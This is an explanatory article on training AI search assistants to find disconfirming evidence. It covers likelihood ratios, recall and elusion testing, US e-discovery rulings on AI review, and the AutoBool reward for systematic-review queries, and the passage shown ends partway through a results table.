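# Training AI search assistants to find evidence against a claim

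## The reviewer, the claim and the search tool

In many professions, one person's job is to test another's claim by trying to refute it. A lawyer looks for documents that contradict the other side's account of events. A patent examiner looks for an earlier publication that already describes the invention. Peer reviewers similarly test the claims in scientific papers, and outside evaluators test developers' claims that their AI systems are safe. Each of these people is a *reviewer*, and the statement they try to refute is the *claim under test*. Much of their work is searching through documents, and AI tools now do part of it. Any AI tool that looks for documents on a reviewer's behalf is a *search assistant*.

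Suppose a used-car seller says that the car has never been in an accident, and the buyer pays an inspector to look into its history. If the buyer wanted only the date of the last oil change, the inspector could find the invoice and stop. But no single document can confirm that the car was never in an accident, so the inspector has to work out what records an accident would have left (a body shop's bill, an insurance payout, a police report) and look for each one where it would be kept. Ten clean safety inspections are weak evidence for the seller's claim, because a well-repaired car would pass them too. If the inspector finds no sign of an accident, somebody still has to decide how strongly that supports the claim.

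People do not look for evidence against a claim by default. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews psychological work on the "positive test strategy", the habit of looking for things that would occur if a working hypothesis were true. When those things are rare, this strategy is close to the best way of gathering information. But a search engine returns pages that match the query, so a query based on the hypothesis brings back a sample skewed towards it. A search assistant that uses the claim under test as its query has the same problem.

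Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe a case of this gap between answering and checking in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They asked GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, how many constraints a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. After several faulty arguments, the model gave a correct proof of a lower bound. The researchers then found a construction that matched the bound exactly and believed they had a new result. But Alon had published the same bound, with the same proof, in a short paper nearly three years earlier. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it produced the reference. That query came after the researchers had learned of Alon's paper, so it is weak evidence that they would have found the paper in time. Still, they had originally asked the model only for an answer, and nobody had asked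 it to challenge the claim that the answer was new.

### What counts against a claim

*Disconfirming evidence* is evidence that is more probable if the claim is false than if it is true. The measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* defines for any two competing hypotheses. Writing $h$ for the claim and $e$ for the document, the version a reviewer needs is

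$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(e \mid h \text{ is false})}{P(e \mid h \text{ is true})}$$

Evidence counts against the claim if its ratio is above 1, supports the claim if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1. Multiplying the odds that the claim is false by the ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose one in ten cars of this age has had an accident, which makes the odds of an accident 1 to 9. The inspector finds a bill for a new bumper and headlamp. If 40% of cars that have had an accident have such a bill on file, and 2% of the others do, the ratio is 20. The odds become 20 to 9, and the probability of an accident rises from 10% to about 69%.

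The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states formally that the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on their absolute size. A much rarer kind of bill, with probabilities of 0.4% and 0.02%, would be just as damaging. An angry letter to the garage about a rattle looks bad, but it is almost no evidence if owners of undamaged cars write such letters just as often, because the ratio is then near 1.

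The top line of the fraction is hard to calculate because "the claim is false" covers both a scraped door and a rollover, which leave different documents behind. *Inductive Logic* notes that likelihoods on a catch-all alternative like this can almost never be calculated, and it recommends comparing named rivals instead. This also helps the reviewer, because a named rival ("a front collision, repaired privately for cash") gives some idea of where to look.

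How strongly a single document can count against a claim depends on the claim's form. "Every service took place on schedule" is a *universal claim*, and "This car has never been in an accident" is a *claim of absence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper* explains, in describing Popper's account of science, that the two forms are logically equivalent. "All As are X" means the same as "No A is not-X", and the law of conservation of energy can be restated as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. One genuine counter-instance refutes either kind of claim, because that evidence would have probability zero if the claim were true.

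The counter-instance has to be genuine, and Popper accepted that an apparent one can come from biased observation or faulty measurement. The body shop's bill, for example, may be for another car and have one wrong digit in the registration number. The denominator is therefore seldom exactly zero. It is closer to the rate of clerical error, so the reviewer has to check the document before declaring the claim refuted.

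One broken gearbox is only slight evidence against a *statistical claim* such as "5% of these gearboxes fail". *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) states the standard point that a random sample is logically consistent with every statistical hypothesis under consideration, though more probable under some than others. If the rival figure is 20%, each failure favours it with a likelihood ratio of 4, while each sound gearbox has a ratio of about 0.84 and so slightly favours 5%. Three failures in a random sample of ten give a combined ratio of about 19 in favour of 20%.

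An assistant told to find broken gearboxes will return the three failures and leave out the seven sound ones, and a reviewer who multiplies the factors for those three will get 64. A one-sided search like this distorts the evidence on a statistical claim unless the assistant also reports what it looked through. It does no harm when the claim is that something is absent, provided the document it finds is genuine.

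Claims of absence are common in scholarship, and mathematics has an unusually well-organized collection of them. Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At the end of October 2025, 685 of them were labelled "open", which amounts to a claim that nobody has published a solution. According to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's chapter on these problems in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the label means in practice that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet and failed to find one. Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 each open problem and told it to look for a solution despite the label. It found earlier published solutions to ten. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in a separate paper in German. The paper that settles Problem 515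 proves a more general result in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google's model Gemini over 700 conjectures with the same label. They found existing solutions to eight and credited the model with new solutions to five. They had lowered the second figure to five after reclassifying one solution as an independent rediscovery, so they too had relied on a mistaken claim of absence. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the figure combines new solutions with existing ones and depends on the database's labels being correct. Similarly, eight out of 700 is neither the share of labels that were wrong nor the share of existing solutions that the search found, because nobody knows how many exist.

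### How the tool searches and how it learns

The basic component of a search assistant is the *retriever*, which takes one query and returns a list of documents. Some retrievers match words. Others use a neural network to turn the query and each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. A *search agent* is a language model that writes its own queries for a retriever, opens documents and decides when to stop. GPT-5 was working as a search agent when it looked for solutions to Erdős's problems.

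Developers improve search agents by reinforcement learning, which repeats three steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, say eight searches on one claim. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program, or another model, gives each attempt a score.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model so that the better attempts become likelier and the worse ones less likely.

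What the agent learns then depends on how it is scored. A *verdict reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a *search reward* depends on which documents the agent found. To compute a search reward, the developer needs a *gold set*, the documents (or facts) that count as correct finds.

*SIGHT* (2026) uses both kinds in a single agent. Its main reward measures word overlap between the final answer and the correct one, with a bonus of 0.1 if the agent searched at all and got some overlap. The agent gets a further 0.2 if its notes on the evidence contain the correct answer, even if its final answer is wrong. *EG-GRPO* (2026) goes further towards rewarding the search itself. Its gold set lists the separate facts that each question requires, all with equal weight, and a language model judge credits each fact once, at the turn where the agent first found support for it.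 *QREF* (2026) trains a model to rewrite an agent's queries and rewards it according to how many of the expected names and things the rewritten queries recover. It also penalizes empty or malformed results, to keep the model from exploiting degenerate queries.

All three systems answer questions, and applying their rewards to a reviewer's task exposes problems that are mostly hidden in question-answering. Suppose counter-evidence exists for 30% of the claims in a training set. An agent that never searches and always reports "nothing found" is right 70% of the time. One that searches, and finds the counter-evidence in three out of four cases where it exists, is right 92.5% of the time. A verdict reward therefore still favours searching, but an agent can earn most of the reward without it, and a correct "nothing found" earns the same whether or not the agent looked. A pure verdict reward also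 gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining, as *EchoSpec* (2026) shows.

A search reward removes the free marks, since the agent has to produce documents. But it rewards only documents in the gold set, so counter-evidence that the labellers overlooked earns nothing. When the claim is true, the gold set of disconfirming documents is empty, so the share of it that the agent found is undefined (zero divided by zero), and the developer has to decide separately what an honest search that finds nothing should earn.

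### Recall, precision and the worth of finding nothing

Two numbers describe how well a search did. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the search found, and *precision* is the share of the documents it found that are relevant. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 documents, and 200 of them are relevant to the claim under test. The tool returns 1,000 documents, 150 of them relevant. Recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and precision is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%.

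Someone then has to do the *screening*, which means reading the 1,000 documents to decide which are relevant, and 850 of them will not be. Meanwhile, 50 relevant documents remain among the 99,000 that the tool set aside, an *elusion rate* (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) of about 0.05%. Accuracy would be a useless score here, because the tool sorts 99.1% of the archive correctly, while a tool that returned nothing would sort 99.8% correctly. A tool could also easily get perfect recall by returning all 100,000 documents, but its precision would be only 0.2%.

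Whether finding 75% of the 200 documents is enough depends on the claim. If any one of them would defeat it, the reviewer can stop after the first few good finds, and the missing 50 hardly matter. If only one would defeat it, the tool misses that document about a quarter of the time, assuming it is no harder to find than the rest. The Erdős problems suggest that this assumption is too optimistic, because the decisive paper may use different words or be in another language.

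That quarter determines the worth of a *null result*, a report that the search found no disconfirming evidence. Suppose again that counter-evidence exists for 30% of claims, that the tool finds it 75% of the time when it exists, and that the reviewer's checks weed out anything spurious. Out of 1,000 claims, 300 have counter-evidence, and the tool misses it for 75 of them. The other 700 have none. The reviewer therefore receives 775 null results, of which 75 are wrong, and the probability that counter-evidence exists after a null result is about 0.10. With a tool that finds it only half the time, 150 null results out of 850 are wrong, or about 0.18. In general, with $p$ for the prior probability and $q$ for the chance of finding what exists,

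$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

If the agent never searched, $q$ is zero and the probability stays at 0.30, however confident the report sounds. For a null result to bring it below 0.01, the tool would have to find existing counter-evidence almost 98% of the time. A second search helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first. A second tool with the same 75% rate, whose misses were independent of the first tool's, would lower the probability from 0.10 to about 0.03. Repeating the same queries with the same tool would leave it at about 0.10. A *stopping rule*, which determines when a searcher may give up, therefore partly determines how much evidence a null result provides.

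Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao, among others, have begun posting failed AI searches on the Erdős problems website. Sawhney and Sellke call these reports a "soft certificate" that no published solution is likely to exist. That seems fair, but the strength of this evidence depends on $q$, which we can't estimate from the ten successes alone because they leave out the solutions that GPT-5 failed to find.

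A search assistant can fail a reviewer by *omission*, when it misses disconfirming evidence that exists, or by *false alarm*, when it puts forward an objection or document that does not count against the claim. These errors harm different people. If a car inspector misses a past accident, the buyer suffers, perhaps a year later when the steering fails, and may never connect the fault with the search. If the inspector mistakes another car's repair bill for this one's, the seller has to spend an afternoon showing the mistake or loses the sale, and the buyer may turn down a good car. The inspector loses time on every false alarm, including those the inspector rules out before telling anyone.

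False alarms are also much easier to notice than omissions. A reviewer who opens an irrelevant document knows it within a minute and can complain to the developer, but an omission looks the same as a correct report that there was nothing to find. Tuning a search assistant on its users' complaints would therefore probably make it raise fewer false alarms and miss more evidence.

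## Electronic discovery: disputes over what a search missed

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial. Lawyers call this stage *discovery*, or *electronic discovery* when the documents are emails, chat messages and other computer files. The requesting side describes the kinds of documents it wants. The producing side searches its own files, removes privileged documents (mainly confidential exchanges with its lawyers) and hands over the rest. The reviewer is the opposing lawyer, who takes no part in the search. The company whose claim is being tested runs the search, and may lose the case because of the documents it finds.

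To discourage parties from hiding documents, court rules require a lawyer to sign each response, certifying that the party made a reasonable inquiry, and allow a judge to penalize a party that hides them. But the opponent sees only the documents it receives, and has no direct way to tell whether a missing document never existed, was missed by the search or was deliberately withheld.

*Qualcomm v. Broadcom* is a well-known case in which such a gap came to light. The chip maker Qualcomm sued its rival Broadcom over patents on video compression. Qualcomm maintained that it had taken no part in the relevant standards committee while the committee was writing the standard, and Broadcom had asked for documents that might refute this claim of absence. Near the end of the trial, in January 2007, a Qualcomm employee admitted under cross-examination to receiving emails from the committee's mailing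 list. Qualcomm later turned over more than 46,000 documents that it should have produced before the trial. In 2008 a federal magistrate judge ordered Qualcomm to pay Broadcom about $8.6 million.

### An honest search that found a fifth

A search can also miss most of the evidence even when nobody is hiding anything. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied lawyers who had a strong incentive to search well because they were preparing their own client's defence. The collection contained about 350,000 pages from a large corporate lawsuit. Salton (1986) gives the experiment's size as 40,000 documents and 40 queries. The search software, STAIRS, matched words anywhere in the text.

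The lawyers described what they needed, and paralegals turned the descriptions into queries, revising them until the lawyers believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and had the lawyers judge them without knowing where they came from. Average recall was about 20%. It may have been even lower, because the researchers sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find missed documents, so the estimate left out any relevant documents elsewhere.

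Precision was much higher, at about 75% according to the course notes in Virginia Tech's *Introduction to IR*, which happens to match the recall the lawyers thought they had. The high precision probably helped to mislead them. Most of the documents they opened were relevant, so the search looked successful, and nothing in the results showed that it had missed 80% of the relevant documents.

The searches missed documents mainly because people used different words for the same event. The lawsuit concerned an accident, and people who were critical of the event called it that. Those who were involved, and may have been to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A query for "accident" therefore worked worst on the documents of the people with the most reason to hide something. STAIRS is long obsolete, and its 20% recall is weak evidence about the recall of current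 tools. But a language model that reads for meaning still has to recognize that "Tuesday's difficulty" refers to the accident.

### From keywords to AI review

*Technology-assisted review*, or TAR, replaces the fixed query with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort documents. *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), by Minerva26, which runs a database of discovery rulings, explains the traditional form. People label a "seed set" of documents, and the program learns from the labels and ranks the whole collection by likely relevance. The lawyers then choose a cut-off and discard everything below it.

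*Continuous active learning* merges the training with the screening:

1. Lawyers label a first batch of documents, which they find with a keyword search or draw at random.
2. The classifier learns which words and phrases separate the relevant documents from the others, and scores every unread document.
3. The lawyers read the highest-scoring unread documents, say the next 200, and label them.
4. The classifier learns again from all the labels so far and rescores what is left. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until new batches contain almost nothing relevant.

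The lawyers discard the remainder unread. Researchers who work on systematic reviews have developed statistical rules for deciding when to stop. The method finds many relevant documents for the amount of reading it requires, but it looks for documents that resemble those already found. Suppose the first batch is full of emails about a "valve failure", while engineers at another plant discussed the same fault as "the pressure thing". Their emails may score low throughout, and the batches can stop turning up relevant documents before anyone opens them. A run of batches with nothing relevant is good evidence that few documents like the known ones remain, but weaker evidence about documents of another kind.

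In generative AI review, lawyers write a prompt that describes what counts as relevant. A language model then checks each document against the prompt and returns a decision with a reason. This method needs no labelled examples.

Judges accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) early and have since argued about how to check it. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck was the first judge to approve its use. According to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), he told lawyers they no longer needed to worry about being the "guinea pig". In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck noted that a statistical estimate of recall at the end can show whether the training worked, so the requesting party does not have to see the seed set. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), he refused to force the city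 to use TAR. He thought it was the better method but held that the producing party is best placed to choose how to search its own files.

The most demanding of the earlier orders came in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation in Illinois in 2018. It required a lawyer who knew the subject to judge a mixed sample of documents that the software had discarded, that people had rejected and that people had marked as relevant, without knowing which group each document came from. The order described an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, though not the only sign of one.

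### Sampling the discarded documents

The usual way to estimate what a search missed is an *elusion test*. Someone draws a random sample from the discarded documents, reads it, and projects the share of relevant ones onto the whole discarded pile. Suppose a company has found 7,500 relevant documents and discarded 500,000. Its lawyers read 2,400 of the discarded ones and find that 12 are relevant, an elusion rate of 0.5%. That implies about 2,500 missed documents in all. Writing $F$ for the relevant documents found, $N$ for the size of the discarded pile, $n$ for the sample and $k$ for the relevant documents in it,

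$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{F}{F + N \cdot k/n} = \frac{7{,}500}{7{,}500 + 500{,}000 \times 12/2{,}400} = 75\%$$

Because 12 is a small count, another sample of the same size might easily have contained 8 or 17. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.26% to 0.87%, which means between 1,300 and 4,400 missed documents and a recall between 63% and 85%. Halving the interval's width would require reading roughly four times as many documents.

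An elusion rate is easy to misread without knowing how many relevant documents were found. Here, 0.5% of the discarded documents were relevant, which means that a quarter of the evidence is missing. If the company had found only 2,500 relevant documents, the same rate would mean that half was missing. The estimate also depends on whoever reads the sample, usually somebody working for the producing side. If that person recognizes only two out of every three relevant documents, the sample actually contained 18, the number missed is 3,750, and recall is 67%. The blind sample in *Broiler Chicken* was a guard against wishful reading, though it doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

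Even at 75% recall, a decisive document may be among the quarter that the search missed, and the elusion test is unlikely to reveal it. Suppose one of the missed documents is an email that warned the chief executive of a defect the company says it knew nothing about. The chance that the email appears in the elusion sample is 2,400 in 500,000, or about one in 200. Finding no relevant documents in the sample would not rule out such an email, because that result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 625 relevant documents among the 500,000.

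Recall also gives that email the same weight as a routine status report. A tool that found the warning but missed 2,500 status reports would score 75%. A tool that found 7,500 status reports but missed the one warning would get the same score, even though it failed to find the document the reviewer needed.

### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.*, subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accuse the company of monopolizing its market. On 30 June 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the federal court for the Northern District of California signed an order about how LinkedIn could search for documents that might support their claim.

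LinkedIn planned to search in two stages. It would first run 25 search strings over the files of 19 employees and exclude every document that matched none of the strings. The remaining 204,444 documents would go to Relativity aiR, a generative AI review product. According to Minerva26, LinkedIn used no training set and let aiR make the final decision on relevance, while people checked samples of each category of decision.

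The plaintiffs asked Beeler to forbid the search strings and have aiR read everything, arguing that the strings "artificially reduce[d]" what the tool would see. She refused, and eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons at length. The plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 strings was deficient, and had raised no concern when LinkedIn disclosed them on 15 May. She wrote that their worry might have been warranted if they had shown that the strings were too narrow. Having aiR read everything would also have placed a heavy burden on LinkedIn, since the files of just two of the nineteen employees came to about 800 gigabytes. She ordered the two sides to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs return to court if the sides could not agree on specific changes.

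The plaintiffs' concern was mathematically correct, whatever its legal merit. A relevant document has to survive both the search strings and the AI tool, so the recall of the whole search is the product of the recall at each stage. Suppose 10,000 documents are relevant. If the strings catch 80% of them, 8,000 reach the AI tool, and if the tool recognizes 90% of those, 7,200 come out. Overall recall is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An elusion test on the documents that the tool discarded would give a recall of 90%, because it would detect only the 800 relevant documents lost at the second stage and not the 2,000 that the strings had already excluded.

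A case that Beeler cited suggests how large the first loss can be. In the *Biomet* hip-implant litigation in Indiana (2013), the manufacturer used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before it applied TAR. Its own sampling estimated that 1.37% to 2.47% of the original collection was relevant, as was 0.55% to 1.33% of what the keywords had removed. At the midpoints of those ranges, the keywords had removed about 147,000 of some 374,000 relevant documents, or 39%. The ranges are wide, so the true share could be much lower or higher. The judge let the search stand because testing whether TAR on the full collection would find many more documents could have cost a million dollars or more. He considered that expense unreasonable and did not claim that the search was complete.

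The *Schulte* plaintiffs also wanted figures on the second stage: elusion estimates, the tool's error rate and the number of people checking its decisions. Beeler refused this too. Courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", or demands to learn how the other side searched, and allow it only when the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency in what it received. Beeler found "mere speculation" insufficient and held that the number of documents, 204,444, was not in itself a deficiency. The parties' 2023 protocol for electronic files required a side only to disclose that it intended to filter documents with TAR. She counted aiR as a form of TAR, and LinkedIn had disclosed it.

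This test is somewhat circular when applied to omissions, because the plaintiffs need evidence of a deficiency before they can see the elusion estimate, which is the ordinary way to detect one. A requesting party can sometimes find other evidence, such as an email that refers to a missing attachment, a month with no messages, or a letter that a third party kept and the defendant did not produce. The plaintiffs could also see the 25 strings and could have checked them for missing terms. But all of these methods fail when an omission leaves no trace in the documents the reviewer already has.

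The order doesn't make the accuracy of this kind of review any clearer, because its figures give the size of the search but not how much aiR missed. LinkedIn's people were sampling each category of the tool's decisions, so the company probably had most of what it needed to estimate that.

About a week earlier, the parties to *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in the same court, had settled the matter by agreement. According to Minerva26, they agreed to exchange their prompts, validation figures and elusion rates. A side that wanted to run search terms before the AI tool had to say so, compare the number of hits with and without the terms, and let the other side sample the documents the terms had excluded. That sampling measures the loss of relevant documents the terms excluded, which an elusion test on the tool's own discards can't measure.

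Beeler's 12-page order binds no other court, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out, so it is persuasive authority at most. But WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads it as a sign that courts will fit generative AI review into the existing rules for TAR. Minerva26 considers the question open because the *Cerebras* protocol treats generative AI as a separate category.

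### The prompts behind an expert's documents

In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, the roles were reversed, and the side testing the company's account used the AI tool. The foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, which it says they failed to prepare for floods and storms. It hired the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes to testify about how Shell understood those risks, based on its internal records. Shell had produced far more documents than she could read, so her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, filtered them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returned lists of document numbers, and Oreskes, who testified that she had used "AI as a sieve", read the documents on the lists.

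Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) describes the foundation's arguments against giving Shell the prompts, which Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected on 18 May 2026. The foundation said prompts were outside the scope of discovery. Farrish answered that an expert's method is open to examination, and that narrowing the documents was part of Oreskes's method. The foundation also said the parties had agreed to exempt "notes", but he did not think the word clearly covered prompts. Finally, it said Oreskes's team had used only "search terms", which it had already handed over in full, but Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in a sworn declaration. Farrish told the foundation to disclose the prompts or state under oath that it had none.

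On 20 November District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order and added a second ground. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that he held that prompts used to decide which documents an expert reviews are part of "the basis" for the expert's opinions. Federal rules require an expert's report to disclose that basis even if no one requests it. The foundation has until 18 December to comply, but it may have little to disclose, because Kaurov had said he did not keep a complete log of prompts and outputs, and the foundation later maintained that no log existed in any form.

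The difference between a search term and a prompt matters for what the expert gets to see. As Minerva26 explains, the phrase "sea level rise" is only one part of what a person sends to a language model. The person also writes an instruction around it and usually revises that instruction after seeing the first results. "List every document that mentions sea level rise" and "list every document in which the company treats sea level rise as a threat to its terminals" contain the same search term but would return different sets of documents.

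The choice between those two prompts matters because Oreskes is studying what a large company understood over many years, which depends on the balance of its records. It would matter little if she needed only one document to refute a flat denial. A prompt for signs of concern alone would leave out the memos that dismissed the risk, much as an assistant told to find broken gearboxes leaves out the sound ones. Without the prompts, Shell can't tell whether the wording skewed the search in this way, and Oreskes can't show that it didn't.

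Spencer Fane's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts*, another law firm's note, makes essentially this case for disclosure. If the prompts determined which documents the expert saw, nobody can properly test her opinion without knowing how the documents were narrowed down. The note also mentions that the same prompt can produce different outputs. A useful log would therefore have to record the model's version, the documents it received and the lists it returned, as well as the prompts. A search assistant could save all of this automatically, and a reviewer who expects to defend a finding in court now has a strong reason to want one that does.

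### Verification against cost and confidentiality

Oliver ordered disclosure of Oreskes's search method because an expert who asks the court to rely on her judgement has to open her method to challenge. Beeler refused to order it for LinkedIn, which was only handing over documents, because the law presumes that a party has searched properly until someone shows otherwise. From a reviewer's point of view, this is odd, because Shell can already search its own documents for anything that Oreskes's filter left out, while the *Schulte* plaintiffs can't search LinkedIn's.

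Mayer Brown (2026) criticizes the May order and calls the precedent for it thin. The firm would treat such prompts like keyword searches or exchanges with a research assistant, and it expects demands for ever finer detail, down to complete prompt histories. American courts also protect a lawyer's *work product*, the material prepared for a lawsuit, with the strongest protection for the lawyer's opinions and strategy. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) says that prompts written by lawyers probably have this protection. This makes sense because a good prompt for finding the most damaging documents would have to describe what the lawyer fears they contain.

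This objection is much weaker against numbers, because an opponent can't learn anything about strategy from an elusion rate. Reading a sample of 2,400 documents at one minute each takes 40 hours, a modest expense in an antitrust case. It costs more if the other side then hires its own statistician, disputes the sample and demands a second search. Holland & Knight (2026) complain that opponents and government lawyers already treat AI as if it made discovery free, and sometimes insist that a company run it before narrowing the files with search terms. Holland & Knight argue that companies use these tools to cut costs, not to widen the search.

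An omission harms the producing company only if someone finds out, and may even help it. If courts seldom require a company to reveal its recall, it has little reason to measure recall carefully or to pay more for a tool that improves it.

For now, the practical remedy is to negotiate disclosure in advance. DLA Piper (2026) read *Schulte* as confirming that using generative AI does not by itself oblige a party to disclose more. WilmerHale, which welcomed the ruling, and Minerva26, which was uneasy about it, both advise parties who want an opponent's figures to write that requirement into the protocol before the search begins. Negotiation works best between two companies that each hold files the other needs. A group of subscribers suing LinkedIn has few documents of its own, so it has much less to offer in exchange.

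## Systematic reviews: rewarding recall and knowing when to stop

In a *systematic review*, researchers try to find all the studies on a narrow question, such as whether a certain drug prevents migraines, and combine the results. Unlike LinkedIn's lawyers, they face no opponent, and they normally publish how they searched so that others can repeat it. The claim they test is usually that a treatment works or that a diagnostic test is accurate. Such claims are statistical, so one failed trial rarely refutes them, and the researchers need all the results.

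Reviewers write a *protocol* before they search, stating the question and the inclusion rules. A rule might admit "randomized trials that compared the drug with a placebo in adults and counted attacks for at least 12 weeks". It covers who took part and what the researchers measured, but not the results, so a trial in which the drug failed qualifies just as a successful one does. Fixing the rules early also makes it harder to exclude an unwelcome trial. If the reviewers decide after reading it that 12 weeks was too short, anyone can compare the finished review with the protocol and see the change. Under a protocol, the assistant that looked for broken gearboxes would have had to return the records of all ten, including the seven sound ones.

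A gold set that includes every eligible study, whatever its result, is seldom empty, whereas one limited to evidence against a claim is empty when the claim is true. A developer can therefore compute recall in the same way for true and false claims, and favouring one side doesn't increase the search assistant's reward. This requires much more reading, because the assistant has to retrieve the supporting studies too.

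### Writing the query

Review authors mostly search databases of abstracts, such as PubMed for medicine, with *Boolean queries*, which patent examiners also use. A simple one is "(migraine OR hemicrania) AND (topiramate OR Topamax) AND (randomized OR placebo)". Each OR widens the search by adding a synonym, and each AND narrows it by requiring another concept. The query misses a study if its database record contains none of the terms for one or more of the three concepts.

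The librarian Tay points out in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search* that it is often better to leave outcomes out of the query, because researchers describe them in so many ways. For a reviewer, adding "AND (effective OR reduced)" would also favour trials that reported success, which would partly undo the neutrality of the protocol.

Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) report in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* that specialist librarians can spend weeks on a single query. The researchers had ten language models write queries for about 70 medical reviews. The best combination of model and prompt, which used OpenAI's o1, reached an average recall of 0.65, while the human experts' queries reached 0.84. Two earlier studies of the same task had reported best recalls of about 0.50 and 0.15. The study with the lower figure had not checked whether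 the models' queries were valid, so it counted many that returned nothing.

### AutoBool: a reward for recall

In *AutoBool* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers then trained a model for the job. They started with 75,676 open-access articles labelled as systematic reviews and took the studies cited in each one's results section as its gold set. Filtering left 65,588 topics. They trained on the older half, published up to October 2021, and kept the newer half for testing. Their main test used 1,000 random topics published after 1 November 2024, which the underlying model was unlikely to have seen.

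Nobody knows the best query for a topic, so the model had no correct answers to imitate. It could still learn through reinforcement learning, because a program can run any query and score the results. The model reads a review's title and writes four different queries. The program runs each one in PubMed, compares the results with the gold set, and sets the reward based on the query's recall $r$ and precision $p$.

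The main part of the reward is

$$F = M \cdot r + M \cdot r^{\alpha} \cdot \log_{101}(1 + 100p)$$

The first term rewards recall, and the second rewards precision but is multiplied by $r^{\alpha}$, so precision adds little until the query finds most of the relevant studies. A larger $\alpha$ makes this condition stricter. The logarithm runs from 0 to 1 and rises steeply at first, so going from 1% to 2% precision adds about twenty times as much as going from 50% to 51%, which suits the task because the first change halves the amount of reading.

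The researchers set $M$, which determines the scale, to 10. The model also gains or loses 10 points for the query's format and another 10 for its validity. A valid query returns at least one result and fewer than 200,000. A query that returns nothing gets −20 in place of $F$, and one that returns only irrelevant documents gets −5.

Suppose a topic has 50 relevant studies. A broad query finds 45 of them among 2,250 documents, for a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.02. A narrow one finds 25 among 125 documents, for a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.20. With $M = 1$, their rewards are:

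| Query | Relevant studies found | Documents to read | Reward at α = 2 | Reward at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 45 of 50 | 2,250 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Narrow | 25 of 50 | 125 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

The broad query receives the higher reward at both settings, though the gap is much smaller at the lower one. At α = 0.5, a query that found only half the studies would receive a higher reward than the broad query once roughly 60% of its results were relevant. At α = 2 it never could, because the reward for a recall of 0.5 cannot exceed 0.75.

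The multiplier matters because a query can have high precision while finding few of the relevant studies. If the reward were $r + p$, a query that returned one relevant study and nothing else would score 1.02, while the broad query would score 0.92. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with this simpler reward, using a prompt that asked for the query straight away, its average recall fell from 0.70 to 0.46. With prompts that made the model reason first, the simpler reward gave slightly to moderately higher recall, so the multiplier isn't always necessary.

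They also tried F3, a standard score that combines recall and precision and is meant to give recall more weight. Average recall dropped to 0.37. Their printed formula swaps recall and precision in the denominator, which would give precision more weight. If their code has the same error, the experiment didn't test F3 properly. But even the correct formula scores the narrow query in the table higher, at 0.43 to 0.17, so F3 looks like a poor reward for this task anyway.

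### What the trained model achieved

The trained model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table compares the results of its best version on the 1,000 newest topics with the best results from prompting alone.

| System | Average recall | Topics with recall above 90% | Average documents returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.35 | 6.5% | 514 |
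| Qwen3-4B, trained with AutoBool | 0.70 | 32.3% | 732 |
| OpenAI's o3, prompted | 0.69 | 31.8% | 552 |

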